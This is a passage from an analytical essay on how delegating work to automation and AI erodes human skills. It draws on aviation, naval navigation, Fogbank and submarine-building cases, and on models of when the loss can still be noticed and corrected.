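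The more pessimistic researchers accept part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with fast-moving decisions. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference or deskilling disempowering in itself. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

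Whether an AI delegate widens a person's choices depends on how well it represents them. Some people who sent messages written by Claude later said the words did not feel like their own. The council could check how well the AI represents residents by asking a random sample what they want before they see its draft, then comparing their answers with the objections they send. Residents would also need to be able to correct or dismiss their delegate.

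The council's own AI system needs a different test. An auditor can rerun it on the same proposal with the opposite public opinion, which is impossible with a meeting of human councillors. The auditor could give it one set of public comments that mostly oppose a library closure and another that mostly support it, with equally good arguments in both. If its recommendation never changes, residents have no influence over that part of the decision. The auditor would still have to check how often councillors depart from the recommendation, and why.

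## Past losses of skill and how long repair took

Organisations lost skills long before modern AI, and a few left records of when people stopped doing the work, when someone noticed the loss and how long repair took. Researchers can use these records to check estimates of the delays, which otherwise rest on calculation or assumption. Airline flying has the fullest record because investigators examine every serious accident.

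### Cockpit automation and the early warnings

The flight management computer spread through airliners in the early 1980s, when autopilots that hold a height and heading had already been in use for decades. Pilots enter the whole route before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and works out when to turn, climb or slow down. The autopilot can follow the route from just after take-off until landing. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes pilots treating navigation as a programming job to finish before departure.

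Bainbridge gave an early warning about automation in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." In 1994 US accident investigators found that pilots had failed to monitor the flight properly in 31 of the 37 airline accidents they reviewed. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, published a report on crews and automation. According to the FAA's later summary, the report's main concerns were how crews managed the automation and whether they knew what the aircraft was doing. The report is therefore not good evidence that the FAA knew in 1996 that pilots were losing their manual skills and took 17 years to respond.

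Concern about manual skill became prominent in official reports between 2010 and 2013. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes a 2010 test in which 30 experienced airline pilots used only basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, although 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The study attributed the low scores partly to declining skill. But a single test cannot establish a decline, because the same pilots might have scored as badly ten years earlier.

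### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

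BEA found that the co-pilots in this crash had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, during basic training and when they first qualified on an Airbus, in exercises where they expected the warning. They may therefore never have had the skill they needed, which would make this a case of never-skilling. BEA also concluded that training at the time limited pilots' ability to maintain basic flying skills as well as to acquire them, so deskilling may have contributed. But the investigators had no measurements of how well these two pilots had once flown by hand, so their findings don't prove, as people often claim, that automation made pilots forget how to fly.

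Some of the causes had little to do with practice. The crew received no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

The accident record therefore shows that some crews mishandled aircraft when automation failed or confused them, but not how much skill pilots in general have lost. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, reported an increase in manual handling errors without giving its size. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, noted that the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been. Automation had helped to lower that rate, and could have hidden a decline in pilots' unaided performance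 during the same years.

### Which skills pilots kept

To test unaided performance, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. Yet in that condition they strayed from an assigned height in only 5 of 48 cases while descending towards the airport, and quickly broke off the few approaches that went wrong. They did worse when climbing away from an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

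The pilots found thinking ahead harder. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. None had recently practised navigating this way, but nearly all could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon. Their errors came mostly from failing to check the chart and work out what came next.

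The researchers also made every airspeed display wrong, much as ice had on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. The test was harsher than a normal flight because the researchers had disabled the system that announces instrument failures and told the other pilot not to offer help.

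These results match those of an older experiment summarised by Casner and colleagues. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. The erosion lag for unpractised cognitive skills can therefore be four months or less.

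Airline pilots fly constantly, so they might keep these skills by following what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulator session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight lose the skill. But the study covered only 16 pilots in one session, and the cause could run the other way, since pilots who find the task hard to follow may let their minds wander. Nobody had tested the pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show when any skill was lost.

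### Ten years of advice

In the summer of 2009, within months of the crash, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, flying at high altitude with reduced automatic protection, and approaching a stall. On 9 September, 100 days after the crash, the manufacturer Airbus recommended similar training to all operators. Search teams did not recover the flight recorders until 2011, so both companies acted before anyone knew exactly what the crew had done.

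Regulators took longer to require new training. Another 2009 crash, of a regional airliner near Buffalo, New York, helped prompt new US training rules, according to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*. The FAA published them in November 2013 and gave airlines until 2019, ten years after the crash, to comply. The rules require simulator training in recovering from stalls, coping with unreliable airspeed, and flying departures and arrivals by hand.

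The January 2013 alert was quicker but only encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, a remedy similar to the one Bainbridge had proposed thirty years earlier. Three years after the alert, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

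Some airlines' policies worked against the advice. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" surroundings, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such surroundings. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, even during tests. The FAA was also introducing precise satellite-guided routes, which left pilots fewer chances to practise manual flying.

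In November 2022, almost ten years after the alert, the FAA published detailed guidance in *Flightpath Management*. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and to practise without the flight director. It also advises against fixed monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. The guidance has no legal force, and it still lists declining manual skill as a possible weakness. It gives no figures showing whether pilots' unaided performance had improved since the alert.

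Counting crashes would not settle this either. Air France had replaced all the probes of the suspect type by 11 June 2009, so better probes, rather than better training, could explain a later absence of similar accidents.

Repair has remained possible because new pilots still learn to fly by hand in small aircraft, airlines own simulators, and regulators can order practice. If pilots had learned manual flying only in airliners without flight management computers, instead of in small aircraft, the last of their teachers would have been retiring when the detailed guidance came out in 2022. A pilot who was 25 in 1982 reached the US airline retirement age of 65 that year.

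### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy chose to stop teaching celestial navigation and later reversed that decision. This method uses a sextant, an accurate clock and an almanac to find a ship's position from the height of the stars above the horizon. Satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. The Naval Academy dropped its required course in 1998, and the Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, with enlisted sailors due to follow the next year.

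The Navy worried that an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation, so it brought back training in celestial navigation without waiting for a measured loss of skill. It first resumed the training five years after ending it, and the Naval Academy reversed its own decision to drop the training after 17 years.

Restoring the courses was fairly easy because the method was fully written down, the government still published the almanac every year, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. Students can learn the principles in a few hours, but getting a good position from a moving deck takes much more practice. The course dates therefore show how long it took to restart teaching, and restoring the skill across the fleet may take considerably longer.

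### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. Production ended in 1989, and the government later shut down the plant. Around 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the production process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

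The agency had recognised the risk early and planned for it, but the auditors found that it did not carry out the plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008, and the agency spent nearly $70 million on the production problems. Rebuilding, including the construction of a new plant, took about eight years from the decision to refurbish.

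Better records would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the original workers could not have written down what they did not know. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that they had not fully understood why their process succeeded. Unlike the Navy's navigators, the agency had no other institution to learn from, but it could keep trying because it had money, some old documents and a customer, the Navy, that still needed the warheads.

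### The Astute submarines

Britain ordered its Astute submarines in 1997, long after most of the design work on the previous class had ended. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness started no new submarine between 1993 and 2001 and shed most of its workforce. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its technical staff and expected the contractor to take more responsibility.

By 2002 the design was badly behind schedule. In 2003 the ministry and the builder, BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract, and both accepted higher costs. They also brought in experienced staff from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The first boat was launched in 2007 and entered the navy in 2010, almost five years late.

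Lost skill explains only part of this delay. In a 2011 study, the research organisation RAND also cited the contract and difficulties with new computer design tools. Astute still illustrates that an outside teacher can help a great deal, though getting one depends heavily on a customer willing to pay. Such teachers are also hard to find, because few countries can build nuclear submarines and even fewer would lend their designers to another navy.

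### The delays side by side

Nobody tested the people involved at regular intervals in any of the four cases, so the erosion lag cannot be separated from the reporting lag. The table gives the combined lag, from when practice stopped or decreased to when a loss was recorded.

| Case | Erosion and reporting lags together | Decision lag | Rebuilding time | What made repair possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
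| Airline flying | About 30 years | Up to 3 years for advice, 6–9 for compulsory training | Unknown | Hand flying in basic training, simulators, regulators who can order practice |
| Celestial navigation | No loss recorded; 5–17 years until training resumed | Included in the previous column | About 5 years to restore courses | Written methods, teachers at another academy |
| Fogbank | About 11 years | Short, but the agency carried out its plan poorly | About 8 years | Money, some records, a customer with no substitute |
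| Astute | About 10 years | About 1 year | 4–7 years | Money, designers from an American firm |

The decision lag was shortest where the loss of skill was delaying something the customer had already ordered. Airlines could fly safely on most days without better manual skills, which made it easier to put off compulsory training.

The long first delay in aviation partly reflects how gradually automation spread, so it does not mean that pilots kept their skills for decades. The 1971 experiment suggests that some of their skills could have faded within months after they stopped using them.

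### A skill that airlines did not miss

Airlines gave up celestial navigation too. Many long ocean flights once carried a navigator who measured the positions of stars through an opening in the cockpit roof. From the late 1960s, airlines replaced navigators with inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements. Few airline crews today could find their position from the stars.

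Airlines have not tried to restore pilots' lost ability to navigate by the stars, even though jamming of satellite signals has become a regular problem near war zones. Passengers are no less safe, because crews can use inertial systems, which do not depend on those signals, as well as radio beacons and help from air traffic controllers. The Navy decided differently because its ships may have to operate far from any beacon while an enemy tries to cut off every signal.

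Many other losses have probably mattered as little. Margondai and colleagues note that Plato condemned writing for weakening memory, yet few people now think literacy has made humans less capable. They also cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That is weaker evidence, since people whose memory is failing may stop using phones and computers.

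### Why famous failures mislead

Fogbank and Astute are well documented because they went wrong. Suppose 100 organisations each give up a skill. Sixty never need it again, thirty need it and rebuild it in a year, and ten need it and take eight years to rebuild it. The forty that need the skill take an average of 2.75 years to rebuild it, but auditors write reports only about the ten that take eight. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that organisations always need a lost skill again and take eight years to rebuild it.

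Other gaps in the record make the estimates too short instead. An organisation that never recovers a skill has no repair time to record, so the average of completed repairs understates how long repair takes. Losses that nobody has noticed are also missing. If half of all losses surface after five years and half after forty, a historian looking twenty years after they began would find only the first half and would estimate the lag before losses surface at five years.

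Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often a lost skill causes trouble and understate how long a loss can stay hidden. They could make rebuilding seem either slower or faster than it usually is. Fogbank and Astute show that repair can take four to eight years even for a government with money and a strong reason to hurry, but they can't show how common this is.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every course the Navy dropped in 1998 or every material whose production ended in 1989. Researchers could then count how many of the skills were needed again and measure how long each took to restore. An employer that delegates work to AI could start its own list on the first day, recording when it hands over each task and how well staff did on a test of that task beforehand.

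## Whether warning comes before correction stops being feasible

An employer that tests its staff before handing over a task can find out later how much skill they have lost. It finds out in time to correct the loss only if the erosion lag, reporting lag and decision lag together are shorter than the correction horizon (E + R + D < H). The table applies this condition to one professional, one profession and a public's political voice. Figures marked "measured" come from current records, those marked "borrowed" come from older settings without AI, and those marked "guessed" rest mainly on assumptions.

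| | One professional | One profession | A public's political voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion lag (E) | 1 month–2 years, borrowed | About 2 years, guessed | 1–20 years, guessed |
| Reporting lag (R) | 1–5 years, guessed | 1–12 years with regular tests, borrowed | 1–9 years, measured |
| Decision lag (D) | Up to 6 months, guessed | 1–9 years, borrowed | 1–9 years, guessed |
| Sum | 1–7½ years | 4–23 years | 3–38 years |
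| Correction horizon (H) | 5–30 years, guessed | 23–33 years, guessed | 8–50 years, guessed |
| Warning in time? | Usually | Yes, if tests are frequent | Unknown |

The professional is an engineer who has handed over all fault tracing. A recent trainee could lose a quarter of the skill within about three months, while a veteran might take two years to lose half of it. If the engineer traced one planted fault a week without the agent, a 50% slowdown would show after about 63 weeks. Someone relying only on ordinary results, like the doctor in the colonoscopy example, might wait almost five years. Even the slowest combination takes seven and a half years, so the warning comes while the engineer can still correct the loss, unless the teachers leave or the employer stops allowing practice before then.

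Suppose a profession has 100 experts, who each work for 33 years after ten years of training, and that from some day on no junior learns to do the hardest work unaided. The number of experts falls by 5% in less than two years. The last expert retires in year 33, so a junior who needs ten years beside an expert has to start by year 23. If skills were surveyed every ten years, and compulsory training then took nine years to introduce, as it did for US aviation regulators, the training would not arrive until year 23. About 30 experts would be left, all due to retire within a decade. With a yearly test, the training would arrive by year 12, when 64 experts would still be working.

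A fall in hiring threatens teaching less. If entry stays 11% to 19% lower, as US payroll data suggest for occupations exposed to AI, the profession shrinks but never runs out of people who can teach newcomers.

The figures for political voice are very little help in judging whether warning would come in time for correction. Expert ratings of democracy took about a year to show the abrupt US decline and about nine years to establish the slow worldwide one. Nobody has measured how fast delegation to AI reduces people's influence, or how long they keep the power to restore it. The horizon of 8 to 50 years comes from simulations with weak inputs in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026).

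### What closes the horizon

Retirement dates are easy to work out from people's ages, and most are decades away. But the cost of working without AI could make correction infeasible much sooner.

Suppose the debugging team fixes 150 faults a month with its agent and could fix 60 alone. Giving up the agent entirely would cut output by 60%, but giving it up for one day a week would cut output by only 12%, to 132. If a better agent later raises the joint total to 600, the cuts would be 90% and 18%. A weekly day without the agent can never cut output by more than a fifth, however good the agent becomes. A company can therefore keep its staff in practice long after a full return to unaided work stops being feasible, unless it signs contracts that need the agent running every day.

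Competition pushes companies towards such contracts. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more control to AI, perhaps until they cannot compete. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying to develop a human skill because they expect AI to take over the task. Correction can then start to become less feasible before the AI is any good at the work.

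A population may also stay dependent on AI after the advantage that made people adopt it has gone. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people copy peers who do better work, gain skill when they work alone and lose it when they use AI. If a fully skilled person's work is worth 1, a population of experts switches to AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With one assumed speed of relearning, a population that has lost its skills switches back only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32. People who give up AI do poor work at first and are rarely copied until they have relearned enough to do better than AI users, and many go back to AI before then.

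Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49, which makes a return easier. The speed of forgetting doesn't change the threshold, but faster forgetting makes the population easier to trap. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte temporarily raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, four months at the higher value was enough to leave most of them using AI after the value fell back. None of these numbers comes from data on real users.

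The third way correction can stop being feasible is for the people affected to lose the power to demand a change. Delegation alone does not take that power away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Those means might include the right to overrule the AI, another way of doing the work, or institutions that can revise the arrangement. A council that has handed its consultations to AI can still reverse the decision if residents can vote it out and some of its staff know how to run a consultation by hand.

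### What AI forecasts do to the horizon

One widely used forecasting milestone, the "automated coder", arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario showing what the AI Futures Project recommends governments do, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

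Coding agents spread widely in 2025. If software engineers can correct a loss of capacity only until working without AI becomes unaffordable, they could have about three years from then (to mid-2028), five (to 2030) or fifteen (to 2040). A team that tests itself every month could act within three years. A profession that needs 4 to 23 years to notice and respond would miss the 2028 date, would meet the 2030 date only with yearly tests and a quick decision, and could still miss the 2040 date.

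These dates all come from one group, and a median that moves by more than a year in one quarter could move back. The 2030 date comes from a scenario, not a median forecast. The automated coder milestone describes a leading AI company, so a bank or a hospital might reach the same point years later. The milestone also concerns giving up AI completely, which is a much greater sacrifice than a weekly day of practice.

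### How a learner can drift past the boundary

A person can gradually become dependent on AI while their results still look good. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, shows how this can happen when people decide how much to delegate by comparing results. In its model, a learner faces many similar tasks and hands a share p of them to AI. The learner's skill, θ, and the AI's skill, a, each range from 0 to 1. The average loss from errors is (1 − skill)², so a learner with skill 0.4 has a loss of 0.36, and an AI with skill 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

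Skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The first term in the square brackets represents learning from the tasks the learner does alone, and it shrinks as less remains to learn. The second represents decay from delegating, and Δ sets its strength. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that p never changes. Skill settles where learning and decay balance:

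θ = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp).

With p = 0.5 and Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. For someone who delegates only a fifth of the tasks, it settles at two thirds. The learner's starting skill doesn't affect this level, and anyone who later delegates less regains skill.

Now let p respond to results. It changes at the rate

κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²],

where κ is how quickly people adjust. Delegation grows whenever the AI's loss is smaller than the learner's and shrinks whenever it is larger. Because of this feedback, the process has two stable end states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation.

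A boundary separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to a complete loss of skill. It passes through the point where the learner is as skilled as the AI and delegates a share (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + Δa) of tasks. If a is 0.5 and Δ is 2, that share is one third, so a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of tasks will end up fully skilled, while one who delegates 36% will lose all skill.

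As AI steadily improves, the boundary moves, and people who started on the safe side can end up on the other side. If a rises to 0.8, someone with a skill of 0.8 has to delegate less than 11% to stay safe, and the limit is no higher for less skilled people. The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegated 30% has changed nothing, but their skill now falls toward zero.

#### Why results look better first

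When a learner with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, the average loss falls at once from 0.36 to 0.327. With the paper's default settings, the learner's own skill also rises at first, to about 0.43, because most of the tasks are still practice. Delegation then overtakes learning and skill falls towards zero, so a single early test without AI would give no warning of the decline.

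A similar learner who never uses AI eventually does better, at the latest when their skill matches the AI's. A learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 takes 0.74 of the model's time units to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, and 10.9 to match one with a skill of 0.9. Anyone who looks only at results can therefore take much longer to notice the loss when the AI is better.

These time units can't be converted to months because nobody has fitted the model to real learners. The paper's calibration appendix explains how to fit it, using an example with invented data covering four periods of 50 tasks each. In the example, delegation rises from 20% to 38% and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which gives a Δ of about 2.4, but this value does not describe real people. The appendix supports the idea that researchers could estimate the model by regularly giving people randomly chosen tasks without AI. The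 choice has to be random because people who pick which tasks to do alone may keep the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi also name findings that would count against their model, such as early reliance having no effect on later skill among people who started out equally able.

The fall to zero depends on the assumption that delegated work teaches nothing. In a variant where learners also learn from the AI's output, the lower end state rises. If that learning is half as strong as the decay and the AI's skill is 0.9, skill settles at 0.3. Learners in that state still depend on the AI, but they have less skill to regain.

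### When a warning changes nothing

Learners in that model respond only to current results, so a warning might help them. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) describes a decision-maker who knows exactly how much skill AI will erode and adopts it anyway. Output rises before skill declines, and at ordinary discount rates the early gain can outweigh a permanent loss, even if the worker ends up less productive than before.

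Their equation for skill is simpler. A worker who uses AI for a share u of the work settles at 1 − u of their potential skill, so someone who uses it for half the work ends up with half their potential skill. Huang and Vishnoi get the same result for fixed delegation when Δ is 1.

The main difference is who chooses u, the level of AI use. In one illustration, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets it at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of potential instead of 86%. The manager benefits from the extra output and leaves before the skill loss causes harm. Even a perfect, immediate record of the loss would not change the manager's choice, so the decision lag can be endless when the reporting lag is zero.

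The prospects for recovery are more hopeful in the model. A worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years, regardless of how long they relied on it. But that figure follows from an assumed learning rate of 0.3 a year, and experiments on relearning suggest that people can regain a lost skill faster than this.

A permanent split between workers appears only under some conditions, chiefly when AI helps unskilled workers a lot and skilled workers little. Workers who start below a threshold of skill then delegate more and more of their work to AI until they have no skill left, while those above it reach their full potential. If the manager plans over a slightly shorter horizon, the threshold rises, and a worker who had been just above it can fall below. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) finds a similar split in a model of a whole economy, between a highly skilled group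 and a low-skilled group that depends completely on AI. The split would remain even if a planner accounted for the harm that each person's AI use does to the data AI learns from.

Caosun and Aral suggest linking managers' bonuses to the later skills of the people they supervised, much as companies delay the payment of shares. They assume in their model that using AI always causes some loss of skill, so the model cannot describe the customer-service agents who learned from the software's suggestions. It also leaves out new skills that people may develop by working with AI.

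### A simulated date for irreversibility

Sahoo simulates how long governments might take to lose political capacity after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work. In this scenario, AI systems draw attention to dramatic short-term crises, governments spend their money and analysts on those crises, and the staff who could have questioned the AI's recommendations gradually leave. Once capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any government will pay. The simulations reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as registers in which people can contest AI decisions.

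The dates assume that capacity falls by up to 8% a year, in proportion to how much the government delegates, and by another 9% a year when it goes unused. A government that delegates everything and uses none of its own capacity would keep 83% of that capacity from one year to the next. About a fifth would be left after nine years and a twentieth after sixteen, so the date depends heavily on the threshold. Sahoo gets 40 to 50 years with losses of 3% and 2%, and 8 to 12 years with 15% for both.

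Four of the sources cited for the 8% and 9% are poor support for any yearly rate, though some of the others may contain relevant measurements. The paper cites an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* to support a monthly loss of 10% to 20% in complex skills. Short-term memory lasts for seconds and, according to the title, does not decay with time. The paper also cites a study of whether diverse teams help or hinder foreign expansion for the yearly decline of management teams, and an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for the capability lost when an organisation changes its leaders. It cites a 1989 book as having tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but the first privately run prison in Britain opened in 1992.

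The paper also cites a loss of 10% to 15% a month as support for a similar loss per year, although a loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year.

A check against the US budget does not support the estimate. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. If $92 billion were 52% of the total, the whole budget would be about $177 billion, but it is several trillion. The percentages make sense only as shares of combined spending on prevention and crisis response, the two categories the paper compares. They also measure only spending, which can fall without staff becoming less able to question a recommendation.

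Rates of 8% and 9% could still be about right. They are lower than the 39% a year that Benkard's estimate implies for an idle aircraft factory, and higher than the near-zero loss at the architectural firm. But nobody has measured these rates in governments that delegate decisions to AI, so the model's estimate of 15 to 20 years is a guess.

### The case that correction stays feasible

Fast relearning is the best reason for optimism about today's experienced staff, but it does not help people who never learned the task. If Lambiotte is right that the speed of relearning determines whether a population can recover lost skills, each new cohort that learns with AI from the first day makes recovery harder.

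Tracking early indicators, such as the number of juniors hired, could remove most of the reporting lag. AI users may also notice changes in themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* reports a three-wave survey in which respondents' confidence in checking answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%, although people can lose confidence without losing skill.

In Lambiotte's simulations, however, populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users ended in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. In one setting, skill held by people who still worked without AI counted about three times as much towards a return as the fading skill of AI users. A profession would therefore want to know how many members still do the work by hand, as well as how its members score on average.

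AI tutors, like the guided chatbot in the school mathematics trial, might keep correction feasible after the last human expert retires. But once no expert is left to judge, it would be hard to tell whether the tutors' pupils have mastered the hardest work. A profession could prepare for this while its experts are still working by having them write and mark a large set of difficult cases. The cases would slowly go out of date, but a later generation could use them to test itself.

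Compulsory practice is the most direct remedy. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, a rule that fixed the share of tasks people may delegate would remove the lower end state, which exists only when delegation responds to results. The rule would have to be strict, since fixing the share at half still leaves skill at one third when Δ is 2. The resuscitation trials suggest that a simple skill needs much less practice than the model implies. An industry-wide rule would also keep firms from losing customers to domestic rivals that skip practice, but not to foreign ones. Aviation shows that regulators can impose such a rule on an industry that already depends on automation, but that doing so can take most of a decade.

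### The case that it does not

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedies will weaken together. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would spend part of that profit influencing the state and public opinion. Governments could also use AI to shape culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. This would lengthen the decision lag and shorten the horizon. They add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

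The argument applies better to the public than to the engineer or the profession. An engineer can learn from a colleague and a profession can appeal to a regulator, but a public that has lost its influence has no higher authority to turn to. Past recoveries may also be a poor guide, because the US government had the money and authority to restart Fogbank production, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the people who want a capacity back have neither.

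The argument is strongest if AI replaces people in almost every role. Until then, workers and taxpayers keep some of their leverage. The public can also act on what it expects before it loses influence, as the US Navy did when it brought back celestial navigation without having measured any loss of skill. But acting early means accepting visible drawbacks now to avoid a loss that people cannot yet see, and elected governments often put off such decisions.

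A legislature could shorten the decision lag by agreeing on a response in advance. A law passed now could require a public body to have humans decide a sample of cases again if its officials' unaided test scores fell below a set level. Legislators would debate the rule before anyone had lost influence, and the requirement would later take effect automatically. The law would work only as long as someone independent ran the tests and the courts still enforced the result.
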